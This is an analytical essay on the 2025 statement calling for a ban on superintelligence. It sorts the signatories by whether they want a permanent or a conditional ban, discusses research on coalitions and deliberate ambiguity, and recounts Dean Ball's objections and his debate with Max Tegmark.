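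The policies Bannon has backed since then are conditional. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before release, and compared AI to aviation and nuclear systems. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Russell makes the same comparison to argue for licensing.

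*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that at the September event, Bannon wanted the United States to cut China off from American AI technology before turning to regulation at home. None of this rules out a "never" position, since a person can want the government to license powerful AI and also to forbid superintelligence altogether. But none of these accounts shows him publicly supporting both.

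Beck told his listeners that if AI became a general intelligence or a superintelligence, "you're a slave to it", and then said twice that "it has to stop". In the same appeal he read out both conditions for lifting the ban without objecting to them, and added, "That's all you're signing." He accepts AI as a tool, and has since promoted his own product, Glenn AI.

In December 2025, Beck proposed a constitutional amendment that would permanently deny AI systems legal personhood, according to Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025). The amendment would not stop companies from building AI systems, and it would matter most if someone built a machine capable of demanding rights. Beck is evidently willing to call for permanent prohibitions, but his silence about a permanent ban on superintelligence is only weak evidence that he opposes one.

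In Beck's interview, Tegmark offered comparisons that suit each camp. He first likened superintelligence to human cloning, which he said had become "so stigmatized" that it didn't happen. That comparison fits a permanent ban. A few minutes later he compared AI companies with drug companies, which may sell a medicine once regulators have approved it, and with restaurants, which must pass a health inspection before they sell food. Both fit a ban that could eventually be lifted. Blaze Media's write-up of the interview, *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, presents cloning and drug regulation as separate steps in a single plan. A listener could have signed after hearing either comparison, and Beck did not ask which one described the statement.

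### Where the named signatories stand

The table sorts 30 named signatories by their comments quoted above or published with the statement. "No stated view" means only that the institute's release names a signatory without quoting them. Some of these signatories, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have said a lot about AI elsewhere.

| Group | Signatories | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated "never" | Johnnie Moore, Stephen Fry, Yuval Noah Harari | They reject the goal itself, though none uses the word "never" |
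| Stated "not yet" | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jon Wolfsthal, Daniel Kokotajlo, Zvi Mowshowitz | They describe what would make superintelligence acceptable |
| Compatible with both | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Walter Kim, Mary Robinson, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Prince Harry, Mark Beall, Don Beyer, Tristan Harris, Jeffrey Ladish | They object or urge caution without saying whether a ban should end |
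| No stated view | Paolo Benanti, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Beatrice Fihn, Daron Acemoğlu, Frank Wilczek, John Mather, will.i.am, the Duchess of Sussex | The release gives no comment from them |

Some signatories only hint at whether they think superintelligence should ever be built. Robinson, the former president of Ireland, comes close to "never" when she says that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". She recommends "human-centred AI" instead, but does not say whether a superintelligence could ever qualify. Beall and Ladish lean the other way. Beall warns about superintelligence "without proper safeguards", and Ladish objects to developing it with "anything like our current level of understanding". Gordon-Levitt complains mainly about chatbots that groom children and sell advertising, and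 says that this is what the companies mean by superintelligence. His comment gives little idea of what he thinks about superintelligence as the statement defines it.

Signatories' religion and politics don't reliably predict their place in the table. Kim is an evangelical leader like Moore, but he warns against racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests he might accept superintelligence under suitable parameters, though he doesn't say so. Beck found it "mind-boggling" to share a list with Harari, who rejects superintelligence more firmly in his published comment than Beck does in his appeal. Among the Democrats, Congressman Don Beyer spoke of realising AI's "promising potential" while accounting for the risks, and Rice gave no comment in the release.

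A signatory's background can also be a misleading guide to whether they want a permanent ban. Fihn led the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but she may not want superintelligence banned permanently. Benanti advises the Pope on AI, but his signature doesn't show whether he objects to superintelligence on principle or only to building it now.

The institute also chose which comments to publish with the statement, and all 30 people together account for fewer than one in 2,000 of the signatures, so the three "never" and five "not yet" names don't show how common those views are in the coalition. Most of the other signatories belong in the last two groups, as far as anyone can tell from a name on a petition. *The perpetual technological cage*, a post in which one of the less prominent signatories explains the decision to sign, argues that unless superintelligence comes out of a global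 consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. By that reasoning, even a perfectly safe system would be unacceptable if one country built it alone and kept the gains.

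## The case for leaving the end of the ban undecided

The Future of Life Institute published the statement to create common knowledge of opposition, so it needed many different kinds of people to sign the same sentence. A clause settling whether the ban ever ends would have driven some of them away. Without that clause, more people could sign, but readers can't tell from the list of names how many signatories would ever lift the ban.

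### How a list of unlike names creates common knowledge

Psychologists speak of pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but keep quiet because each believes the others disagree. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), the 132 students in the first survey rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. Another survey asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, and those who felt out of step with their peers were less willing to act on their views.

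The same mistake can sustain a practice that most people would drop. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) summarises a 2020 study of young married men in Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Only about 4% of their wives worked outside the home. When the economists told some of the men the true level of support, those men became more willing to help their wives look for work.

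Suppose a conservative radio listener worries about superintelligence and assumes that only liberals and a few computer scientists agree. The listener learns from Glenn Beck's name on the list that a prominent conservative shares the worry, and a Democrat can learn from Susan Rice's name that a prominent Democrat does too. They could have learned this from two separate petitions, but because both names are on one public page, the listener also knows that Democrats can see Beck's name, and the Democrat knows that conservatives can see Rice's. Each can now raise the subject without expecting to surprise the other, and a member of Congress can't easily dismiss it as the other party's obsession.

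The institute's own poll measured opposition, but it can't fully replace a public list of signatories. Its respondents were anonymous and risked nothing by answering, while signatories accept that employers, colleagues and audiences will see their names. The Center for AI Safety adds that critics used to dismiss concern about superintelligence for lacking mainstream scientific and public support, which is harder to do with this list.

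Ishual and co-authors argue in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* that people who agree with a text but hesitate for social reasons also become more willing to sign as the list of names grows. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark reports that someone at a top AI company would have signed but feared the professional consequences. He invited employees in that position to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too.

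The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how fragile such chains can be. In a group of ten employees, the first might be willing to sign alone, the second once one colleague has signed, the third once two have, and so on. All ten then sign. But if the second refuses because of a clause about how the ban ends, the third never sees two signatures, and only the first employee signs. Real workplaces are less fragile because several people usually need about the same number of colleagues to sign first. Even so, a statement can lose more signatures over a clause than there are people who object to it.

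Some of the fear may be misplaced. A commenter on Tegmark's post who appeared to work at OpenAI refused to sign because they found the text too vague, but doubted that any colleague would suffer for signing. The commenter knew of nobody who had met with pushback for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. If the commenter is right, employees have been misjudging one another in a way that a public list can correct. The studies of students and husbands show that pluralistic ignorance exists, but not that it was widespread on superintelligence before October 2025.

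### Signing a text one would have written differently

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares set aside his objections to the wording to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for how closely related groups quarrel over the little that separates them. Mowshowitz gives the same reason for setting aside his own objections.

Soares has fairly large disagreements with the statement. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post urging AI safety researchers to add their names, reproduces a comment by "Nate", evidently Soares, that expresses reservations about both conditions for lifting the ban. He objects to giving the public a veto over progress. He also thinks scientific consensus alone would not be enough, any more than a consensus of alchemists in 1100 could have guaranteed a potion of immortality. But he calls the race to superintelligence "suicidal" and treats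 the disagreement over the conditions as less urgent.

Tsvi, a signatory closer to the "never" position, nearly didn't sign. In a comment that appears in the same post, Tsvi objected that the sentence "sounds like it would be ok" to build superhuman AI after some scientific consensus and public buy-in. Tsvi considers it too dangerous even in many of those cases, but signed after concluding that the statement was technically acceptable as worded. Signatories can add up to 600 characters of explanation beside their names, so Tsvi could record the reservation without asking anyone to change the text. The post suggests that people who think it would be "an immense tragedy" never to build superintelligence should also sign and use the space to say so.

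Ishual's experience with another text gives a rough idea of what happens when a statement doesn't say how a ban could be lifted. Ishual and the co-authors had privately circulated a statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, mostly among safety researchers outside the leading laboratories. Some people who agreed with it still declined to sign. They objected, among other reasons, that they wouldn't support a permanent ban, although the text never mentioned permanence, and that it had no clear mechanism for lifting the ban. Ishual and the co-authors replied that any ban can end once there is a real scientific consensus and grassroots support for ending it, which is close to the conditions in the 2025 statement.

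They don't report how many people raised each objection, and the two texts differed in other ways. Still, a ban with no stated conditions for lifting it apparently sounds like "never" to some people in the "not yet" camp. Including two minimum conditions may reassure them, but it makes people like Tsvi hesitate.

People who had stayed away from earlier appeals signed the 2025 statement. Mowshowitz had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, and *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* was written by a couple who had held off from previous calls to pause AI. The undecided end of the ban may not be why they signed, since AI had also advanced a great deal in the meantime.

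### Agreement without shared reasons

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how judges who disagree about fundamentals still decide cases. They agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein opened his Tanner lectures on the subject with John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary aims.

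The statement partly fits this description. Johnnie Moore thinks it immoral to create superintelligent machines and Stuart Russell wants developers to prove them safe first, yet both can support a prohibition today. But a judge who joins a ruling accepts the whole result, whereas the two camps agree on the ban only until all its conditions are met. The nearest legal parallel is a court that decides the case before it and leaves a harder one until someone brings it.

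*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also discusses how people can agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it covers. The phrase "safely and controllably" is such a formula, because signatories who accept it have very different ideas of how much risk it allows.

John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, which he developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993), is more demanding. In such a consensus, religious believers and secular liberals endorse the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. One test of the difference is whether people would keep supporting the shared principles if their own group became dominant.

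The statement does badly on that test. A "never" camp that controlled Congress would have no reason to stop at a conditional ban, and a "not yet" camp in the same position would probably add a licensing system that offered a way out of the ban. Yet the agreement is more than a truce, because both camps want the prohibition for now and neither accepts it merely to placate the other.

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that lets opponents accept the same text. After the Six-Day War of 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The text did not say "the territories", and Israel read it as meaning some of them, while the Arab states read it as meaning all of them. The resolution became a basis for later peace talks, but the argument over its wording never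 ended. Unlike the parties to that dispute, who disagreed from the first day about what Israel had to do, the signatories of the superintelligence statement agree on what governments should do now and have left one future case undecided.

Ambiguity can bring groups together in domestic politics too. In *Ideas as Coalition Magnets*, Béland and Cox (2016) examine how campaigners built coalitions around sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. They argue that an idea can do this only if it can mean different things to groups with different interests and if influential people use it. Tegmark has used the idea of a conditional ban in this way, and his comparisons with human cloning and with drug approval on Beck's programme gave each camp a comparison that fit its view.

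But a company racing to build superintelligence can't comfortably sign a call to prohibit it, whereas "sustainability" is vague enough for even an oil company to claim. Tegmark reports that none of the chief executives he invited signed. He welcomes this, because he wanted to separate people who would race to superintelligence "safely" from people who oppose the race. Anyone who thinks this is the main disagreement has good reason to be exact about what to do now and leave the end of the ban undecided.

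### Experiments on vague positions and unlikely allies

Tomz and Van Houweling tested whether voters punish vagueness in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009). In August 2007, they surveyed 1,001 American adults online about government services, using a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. Respondents chose between a candidate with one exact position and a candidate whose position covered three points on the scale, such as one who promised to increase services without saying how much. Half the respondents saw the candidates' party labels, and the other half saw candidates identified only by letters.

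Overall, vagueness did not hurt candidates, as respondents chose the vague one half the time. When respondents stood midway between the exact candidate and the centre of the vague candidate's range, more than 60% preferred the vague candidate. But when the exact candidate stood at the centre of that range and there were no party labels, only 32% did.

The researchers also tested the same people with pairs that replaced the vague candidate with one who took an exact position at the centre of the range. When the candidates had party labels, the effect of vagueness depended on which party's candidate was vague.

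| Vague candidate's party | Voters won by vagueness | Voters lost by vagueness | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own | 7 of 14 | 1 of 100 | 5.3 points |
| The opposing party | 4 of 113 | 4 of 23 | None |
| Respondent is independent | 5 of 84 | 2 of 95 | 1.7 points |

Few people switched, and only the gain among a candidate's own party is statistically clear. That gain probably comes from optimism. When respondents guessed where a vague candidate from their own party stood, they placed the candidate about a third of a point closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They didn't place vague candidates from the other party significantly further away. People may treat the statement in the same way, so that a listener who trusts Beck assumes he shares their view on whether the ban should end, and on what terms.

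When candidates had no party labels, people who disliked risk were about nine percentage points less likely to choose the vague one. The estimate was the same for people who were extremely sure of their own position, though for them it narrowly missed statistical significance. A statement that doesn't say how the ban should end may therefore appeal least to the advocates with the firmest views on that question.

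Vagueness doesn't always win support. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas ran a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 presidential election. The unclear position gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents, and lowered her favourability relative to Donald Trump. In *Vote choice under certainty, risk, uncertainty*, Tiemann (2025) argues that modelling a vague position as a gamble with known odds is not enough. Signatories face a similar uncertainty because nobody has reliable odds on whether the ban would end.

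Experiments on endorsements are closer to the case of a list that includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, showed policies to 12,955 people in seven countries and varied who had proposed them. On a seven-point scale, average support was 1.00 when the respondent's own side had proposed the policy, 0.66 when the other side had, and 0.93 when politicians from both sides had, which was not significantly different from 1.00. Joint sponsorship thus raised support by only about a quarter of a point over sponsorship by the other side alone, but it lost little or no support compared with sponsorship by the respondent's own side.

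Trust may explain it. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) studied 1,538 American adults, most of whom read arguments about mandatory vaccination from fictional experts with recognisable cultural values. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, which ran the study, people given conflicting advice believed the experts who seemed to share their values. People with different outlooks can be expected to converge when they all get comparable advice. If so, Beck can persuade people whom Geoffrey Hinton can't, but he would be less persuasive if other prominent conservatives attacked the statement.

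Unlikely allies can also put people off. In the survey experiments in *Coalitions as frames* (2026), some respondents read that an environmental organisation had formed a coalition with a group campaigning on a different polarised issue. This reduced support, partly because respondents became less willing to accept the organisation as an environmental group. That effect was stronger among Republicans. The partner group brought a second cause, whereas the politicians in the COVID-19 experiment backed a single policy, as the statement's signatories do. But readers know Bannon for much besides AI, and some may see a signature next to his as an alliance with the rest of his politics.

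None of these experiments measured willingness to sign a petition or varied how a ban would end. A closer test would randomly assign people to read the statement as written, a version with a permanent ban, or a version with a ban that ends automatically, and ask whether they would sign. Voting also differs from signing, because a vague candidate who wins can pick any policy in the range, while the institute gains no power to decide when the ban ends. Each experiment also recorded reactions only once, before any vague promise had become specific. The results make it plausible that an open text recruits more people than a precise one, but they are not evidence that those people stay united.

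### The argument from timing

The two camps disagree only about what should happen once both conditions are met, so until then they want the same thing from a government. Settling the dispute now would immediately drive away part of one camp, and the other camp would gain nothing unless the conditions were eventually met.

A signatory can set this out as a comparison. Let *V* be the value of having a ban while superintelligence is unsafe, and *c* the amount by which settling the dispute now would lower the chance of getting one. Let *G* be the value to the signatory of their preferred ending, *q* the probability that both conditions are ever met, and *r* the probability that a settlement made today would still hold by then. It is better to leave the question open if

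*c* × *V* > *q* × *r* × *G*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that settling the dispute would lower the chance of a ban by ten percentage points, that *q* is 20% and that *r* is 30%. The left side is then 0.1 × *V* and the right side is 0.06 × *G*. The signatory should leave the question open unless the ending matters to them at least 5/3 times as much as the ban.

Someone who believes superintelligence can never be controlled, as Stephen Fry seems to, will think *q* is close to zero and so has little to gain from the word "permanent". No one can count on a high *r* either, since a later legislature could repeal the settlement. Ishual and co-authors advise supporters to push for their favourite kind of ban once governments are seriously considering some ban. Tegmark would similarly leave legal definitions until the political will for a ban exists.

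The disagreement over whether the ban should ever end might not matter for a long time. The AI Futures Project's target date for superintelligence is 2040, so for more than a decade its supporters could campaign alongside people who want the ban to be permanent.

But the two camps may want different things earlier than that. Yoshua Bengio would need large training runs to build the design he hopes to prove safe, and a "never" advocate has little reason to allow them if they are a step towards superintelligence. That disagreement would come up as soon as a legislature defined what it was prohibiting, before either condition was met.

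The argument also assumes that the main disagreement will not become harder to settle later. It might become easier, because by the time scientists were close to a consensus, people would know what kind of system was being proposed and how much narrower tools had achieved without it. But it might also become harder. After years of campaigning, each camp might have its own organisations and donors, and members who had joined on the understanding that the ban was permanent or, in the other camp, temporary. Companies that expected to profit would be pressing to end the ban.

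If a split at that point would do extra damage *D* compared with a split today, the right side of the comparison becomes *q* × (*r* × *G* + *D*). With the same invented numbers and *G* equal to *V*, leaving the question open is better only if *D* is less than a fifth of *V*.

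## Objections to the wording, and the replies

Dean Ball thought the two conditions for lifting the ban did harm, even if the dispute over ending it could wait. Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He called the statement "counterproductive and silly" and objected most to the condition probably meant to win over people like him.

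### The exchange in October 2025

Ball asked on X how anyone could show that superintelligence was safe without first building it. He concluded that governments would need a "sanctioned venue and institution" for developing it, according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. He argued that this would give a consortium of governments, which already have armies and police, sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. "This sounds to me like the worst possible way to build superintelligence," he wrote. He added that any version of the policy detailed enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign".

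Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog that Scott Alexander answered first. Alexander argued that it is useful for people to declare what they value before anyone knows how to achieve it, because the declaration shows how many people care and specific plans can come later. He compared the statement to early calls to abolish slavery. He also doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

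Ball partly accepted the comparison. He replied that he would have remained silent if the text "had just said 'we shouldn't do this ever'". He was concerned about "until proven safe", his paraphrase of the first condition, because he didn't understand how existing research could continue under it. He thought Alexander was describing an entirely different policy from the one in the statement.

This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had imagined the authors added the clause as a compromise to make the text "more appealing to people like you". "I guess they were wrong," he wrote. Mowshowitz agreed that most people would take the clause as conciliatory. He also suspected Ball was mistaken about himself and would have criticised a permanent ban too, in different words.

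Max Tegmark offered another comparison, saying that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. He preferred practical, incremental work to sweeping declarations, and offered to debate Tegmark live.

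Both comparisons are good replies to the complaint that the statement is vague, but weaker replies to Ball's complaint about the condition. Abolitionists did not ask for a ban that would end once scientists agreed slavery was safe, so no government needed an institution to determine whether it had become acceptable.

### Why a conditional ban may need an institution

Permanent and conditional bans both require governments to define what they are banning and catch anyone who builds it. The other tasks arise only if people hope to lift the ban.

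| Task | Permanent ban | Conditional ban that people hope to lift |
|---|---|---|
| Define superintelligence in law | Needed | Needed |
| Detect violations in every country capable of them | Needed | Needed |
| Research how to make superintelligence safe | Not needed | Needed |
| Judge whether that research has succeeded | Not needed | Needed |
| Decide who may build superintelligence first | Not needed | Needed |

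Ball believes that safety researchers would have to build at least big parts of a superintelligence and study them under constraint. If so, somebody needs an exemption from the ban, and whoever holds it will be ahead of everyone else when the ban ends. A permanent ban would give nobody this head start, but it would still need inspectors with wide powers and the international cooperation that Ball doubts governments can achieve. His reasons for staying silent about a permanent ban are therefore incomplete.

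Ball's argument also depends on somebody wanting to meet the conditions. Under the "not lifted before" wording, the ban continues if nobody does the research. A "never" signatory could accept that outcome and would not need the institution Ball fears, but Yoshua Bengio and Kokotajlo could not accept it because they want the research to succeed. The objection therefore applies mainly to the "not yet" camp, and the two camps might want different institutions as soon as a ban begins.

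A participant named Simeon replied that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz accepts only part of this, because he doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. People who want a halt have since published more detailed plans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances, keep current safe applications available, and last until development can proceed without the risks. Somebody would again have to judge when that condition for lifting the ban had been met.

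### Tegmark and Ball debate the statement

The two men met a month later on the podcast Doom Debates, which released the episode on 21 November 2025. In the transcript published by the host, Shapira, as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark defends something rather different from a ban.

Ball first objected to the definition. He described an AI system that had largely solved mathematics, reasoned about law and wrote code better than any person, and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not consider it inherently dangerous, but he feared that a law against superintelligence would forbid it. The statement sets a higher threshold, superiority at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, so his example might fall outside it. But a legislature that wanted a margin of safety could easily set a lower threshold.

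Tegmark replied that the law did not need to define superintelligence. It could list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that their systems would not cause those harms. He took the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as his model. Ball asked whether he was now proposing a licensing system instead of a ban, and Tegmark said his proposal was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech".

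Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. In fact, the FDA had refused to approve it, and most of the affected children, probably 10,000 or more, lived in other countries. The real history supports his argument better, because the FDA spared most American families by insisting on evidence before sale.

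Licensing also addresses Ball's fear of a monopoly, since competing companies would do the work and the regulator would only judge it. But if a company needed a licence only to release a superintelligence, it could still build one without a licence, which the statement would prohibit. If it needed the licence before building one, Ball's original difficulty would return.

Tegmark moved between these two versions. At one point he said nobody should be "allowed to build it before it can be controlled", and cited nuclear reactors, whose designers must calculate the risk of a meltdown before construction starts. Later he said he would be happy to begin with a single light requirement, that companies make a quantitative case before launch that their system won't overthrow the US government. Ball fairly remarked in closing that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the actual statement.

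Ball also objected to a licensing authority because of who might sit on it. He said he wouldn't be particularly worried if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine justices to vote no. He was much more worried about a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, which might block a beneficial model because it would displace jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. The statement's second condition, public buy-in, makes it more likely, because people can withhold their support for any reason, including fear of losing their jobs.

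Ball would rather let courts deal with harms as they appear and let standards develop over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether those standards might arrive only after superintelligence, Ball said, "Maybe. Yes." That answer would alarm someone who shared Tegmark's view of the danger, but Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of people losing control without regulation above 90%. Even a modest risk of tyranny is a good reason to oppose a powerful regulator if Ball's estimate is right, but almost any workable ban is better than none if Tegmark's is.

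Part of that gap comes from their different expectations of how powerful a superintelligence would be. *What if superintelligence is just weak?*, a reply to a later essay by Ball, criticises him for implying that an AI would have to be all-powerful to wipe people out, and argues that being better than humans would be enough.

Tegmark called the statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He wanted to create the political will for a law first, so that experts like Ball could then draft it. Ball said he would have been open to a text about the guarantees that laboratories should be able to give, depending on the details.

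### Krishnan and the laboratory leaders

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz replied that the statement doesn't apply to ordinary AI. He also pointed out that Krishnan doesn't expect even human-level AI soon, so if Krishnan is right, a ban on superintelligence should interrupt very little for years.

Krishnan's label makes more sense as a prediction about the law that would follow. If legislators can't separate superintelligence from the next few commercial models, as Ball fears, a ban on superintelligence will stop those models too. The label also fits Krishnan's earlier post, "One world government + centralized control of AI = tyranny", quoted in Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. In Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*, he defines success as "Winning the AI race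 = market share". By both standards, a global limit on the most advanced systems would be a threat. Krishnan followed up with questions about the proposal, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #140* (2025), welcomed some of them as the right ones to ask.

Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk had not signed the statement, although the institute published comments from them with it. Gizmodo reports no explanation from any of them. It quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", so he is unlikely to have declined because he saw no danger. The simplest explanation is that these men run companies trying to build the technology.

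Some employees of AI laboratories have since signed a milder text, which assumes that the work will continue. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in 2026 that about 1,337 of them, including senior staff from the major Western laboratories, had asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

### Whether the conditions make the ban permanent

Other critics think the conditions disguise a permanent ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) describes the statement as a call for outright prohibition and a futile attempt to halt technological progress. The commenter who thought no technology since fire had met the two conditions made the same complaint. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos parodied the statement by calling for a ban on supercolliders until scientists agreed that the machines would not create a black hole and the public gave its strong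 buy-in.

Mowshowitz replied that this is roughly what happened, since physicists did reach a consensus that colliders were safe, and that nobody should be allowed to build one without such a consensus. But the physicists could cite cosmic rays, which had struck the Earth with greater energy than any collider for billions of years without destroying it. Scientists have no natural example of a harmless superintelligence, so they would have to reach agreement with much less evidence.

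The condition of public buy-in raises a similar problem. Most people can strongly support a technology even if others are in a moral panic about it, and most households eventually bought a car and a television. But people accepted these machines, and in vitro fertilisation, after seeing what they could do, and a ban on development would prevent the public from seeing what superintelligence could do. People can support a technology before it exists, as millions of Americans did when they gave money towards a polio vaccine for years, but they already knew and feared the disease it would prevent.

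The conditions are demanding, even if pollsters and scientists could agree on how to measure them. The charge that the statement is a permanent ban in disguise is harder to defend. The institute's publicity said "until", and several prominent signatories have explained how they hope to see the ban end. If the ban never ended because scientists never found a way to control superintelligence, the statement would have worked as intended. The critics would be right to complain if the ban continued only because scientists demanded a certainty that no technology can offer, or because people distrusted anything new.

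### Whether naming conditions concedes the principle

People on the "never" side, such as Tsvi, have the opposite worry, that the sentence makes superhuman AI sound acceptable once the conditions hold. The reply is that the conditions are necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient.

That reply is logically correct but may not help much in a negotiation. A homeowner who tells a developer "I won't discuss selling before I see an independent valuation" has not agreed to sell, but the developer will come back with a valuation and the conversation will then be about the price. In the same way, a company with an impressive safety case could quote the statement to a signatory and ask what other objections they had, a question that someone who had signed a permanent ban would not face.

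Kokotajlo's explanation of the clause makes the concession look worse, because the clause failed to persuade Ball, the kind of reader Kokotajlo supposed it was for. It may have persuaded others, such as the safety researchers who declined to sign Ishual's statement because they would not support a permanent ban. Some signatories don't consider the clause a concession. Kokotajlo's own group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it, according to Axios.

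In the debate, Tegmark gave arguments that support both a temporary and a permanent ban. He said that if people could build superintelligence safely in 20 years, they would be better off using controllable tools until then, which suggests that he would accept a safe version. In his closing statement, he said that once superintelligence exists, nobody will be able to earn money and everyone will depend on handouts from a government or a technology executive. That would be true even if the system were perfectly obedient, so a signatory who wants a permanent ban could make the same argument.

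### Conditions the statement leaves out

The two conditions do not specify who would control a superintelligence or who would benefit from it. Ball's sanctioned institution could meet both and still give a few governments unchecked power. When Shapira asked which outcome was his main nightmare, Ball answered, "Basically tyranny." He imagined a small, barely legitimate group in control, a protected middle class living on legal privileges, and a large underclass with little say over their own lives. He thought licensing made this more likely.

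Several signatories had related fears. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, the retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw losing control of a superintelligence as a threat to national security, which the first condition covers. Tegmark also said that Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both feared a future in which American workers lived on handouts, and that faith leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. Meeting the first condition would not prevent the future Bannon and Sanders feared, because a safe and controllable system could still put everyone out of work.

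The statement's defenders can reply that its conditions are minimums, so a signatory may ask for more, as Bengio does in calling for a treaty to share the benefits among countries. They can add that a long list would have driven people away. Tegmark's account of the signatories' motives supports this. He said that conservatives regard a universal basic income as socialism, while people like Sanders find payments from technology companies dystopian. If the drafters had added a third condition requiring that everyone share in the gains, they would have had to specify how or leave another dispute for later.

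Requiring public buy-in might partly make up for the missing conditions, since people who expected to lose their income or freedom would have good reason to refuse consent. But this protects only those whose consent counts, and the statement does not specify which public it means. If it means Americans, they could approve an American monopoly on superintelligence over everyone else's objections.

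## Whether the two conditions could be met, and who would judge

The statement does not name anyone to judge whether its two conditions have been met. Both camps want the ban to last at least until then, so they need a way to tell when that happens. Without one, a "not yet" signatory could claim that scientists and the public now agree, and a "never" signatory could deny it without contradicting the text. They would be arguing about surveys when their real disagreement was over whether to build superintelligence.

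### What scientists would have to agree on

The first condition is a "broad scientific consensus", but the statement doesn't specify which scientists must agree. AI researchers understand how the systems work, but many work for companies that would profit from superintelligence. The smaller number who specialise in safety know more about how such systems might fail, though many chose the field because they were already worried.

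Whoever picks the experts and writes the question could move the result by tens of percentage points. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at an event at Harvard, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. The paper suggests several reasons for the gap: people who attend such events tend to be worried already, the question had changed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years.

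Individual researchers' estimates are just as hard to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three from people who have worked at leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% but gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. The three can't be meaningfully averaged, because they cover different periods and Williams's estimate is conditional on government inaction.

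These figures are forecasts of where AI is heading, so they don't directly measure the statement's first condition, which concerns a future project that somebody claims is safe. A researcher who is very worried today could still accept a particular design later. Scher and colleagues cite a closer measure, from a 2023 survey. Assuming that AI could already outperform people at every task, 38% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, which is too much dissent for anyone to have claimed a broad consensus on safety.

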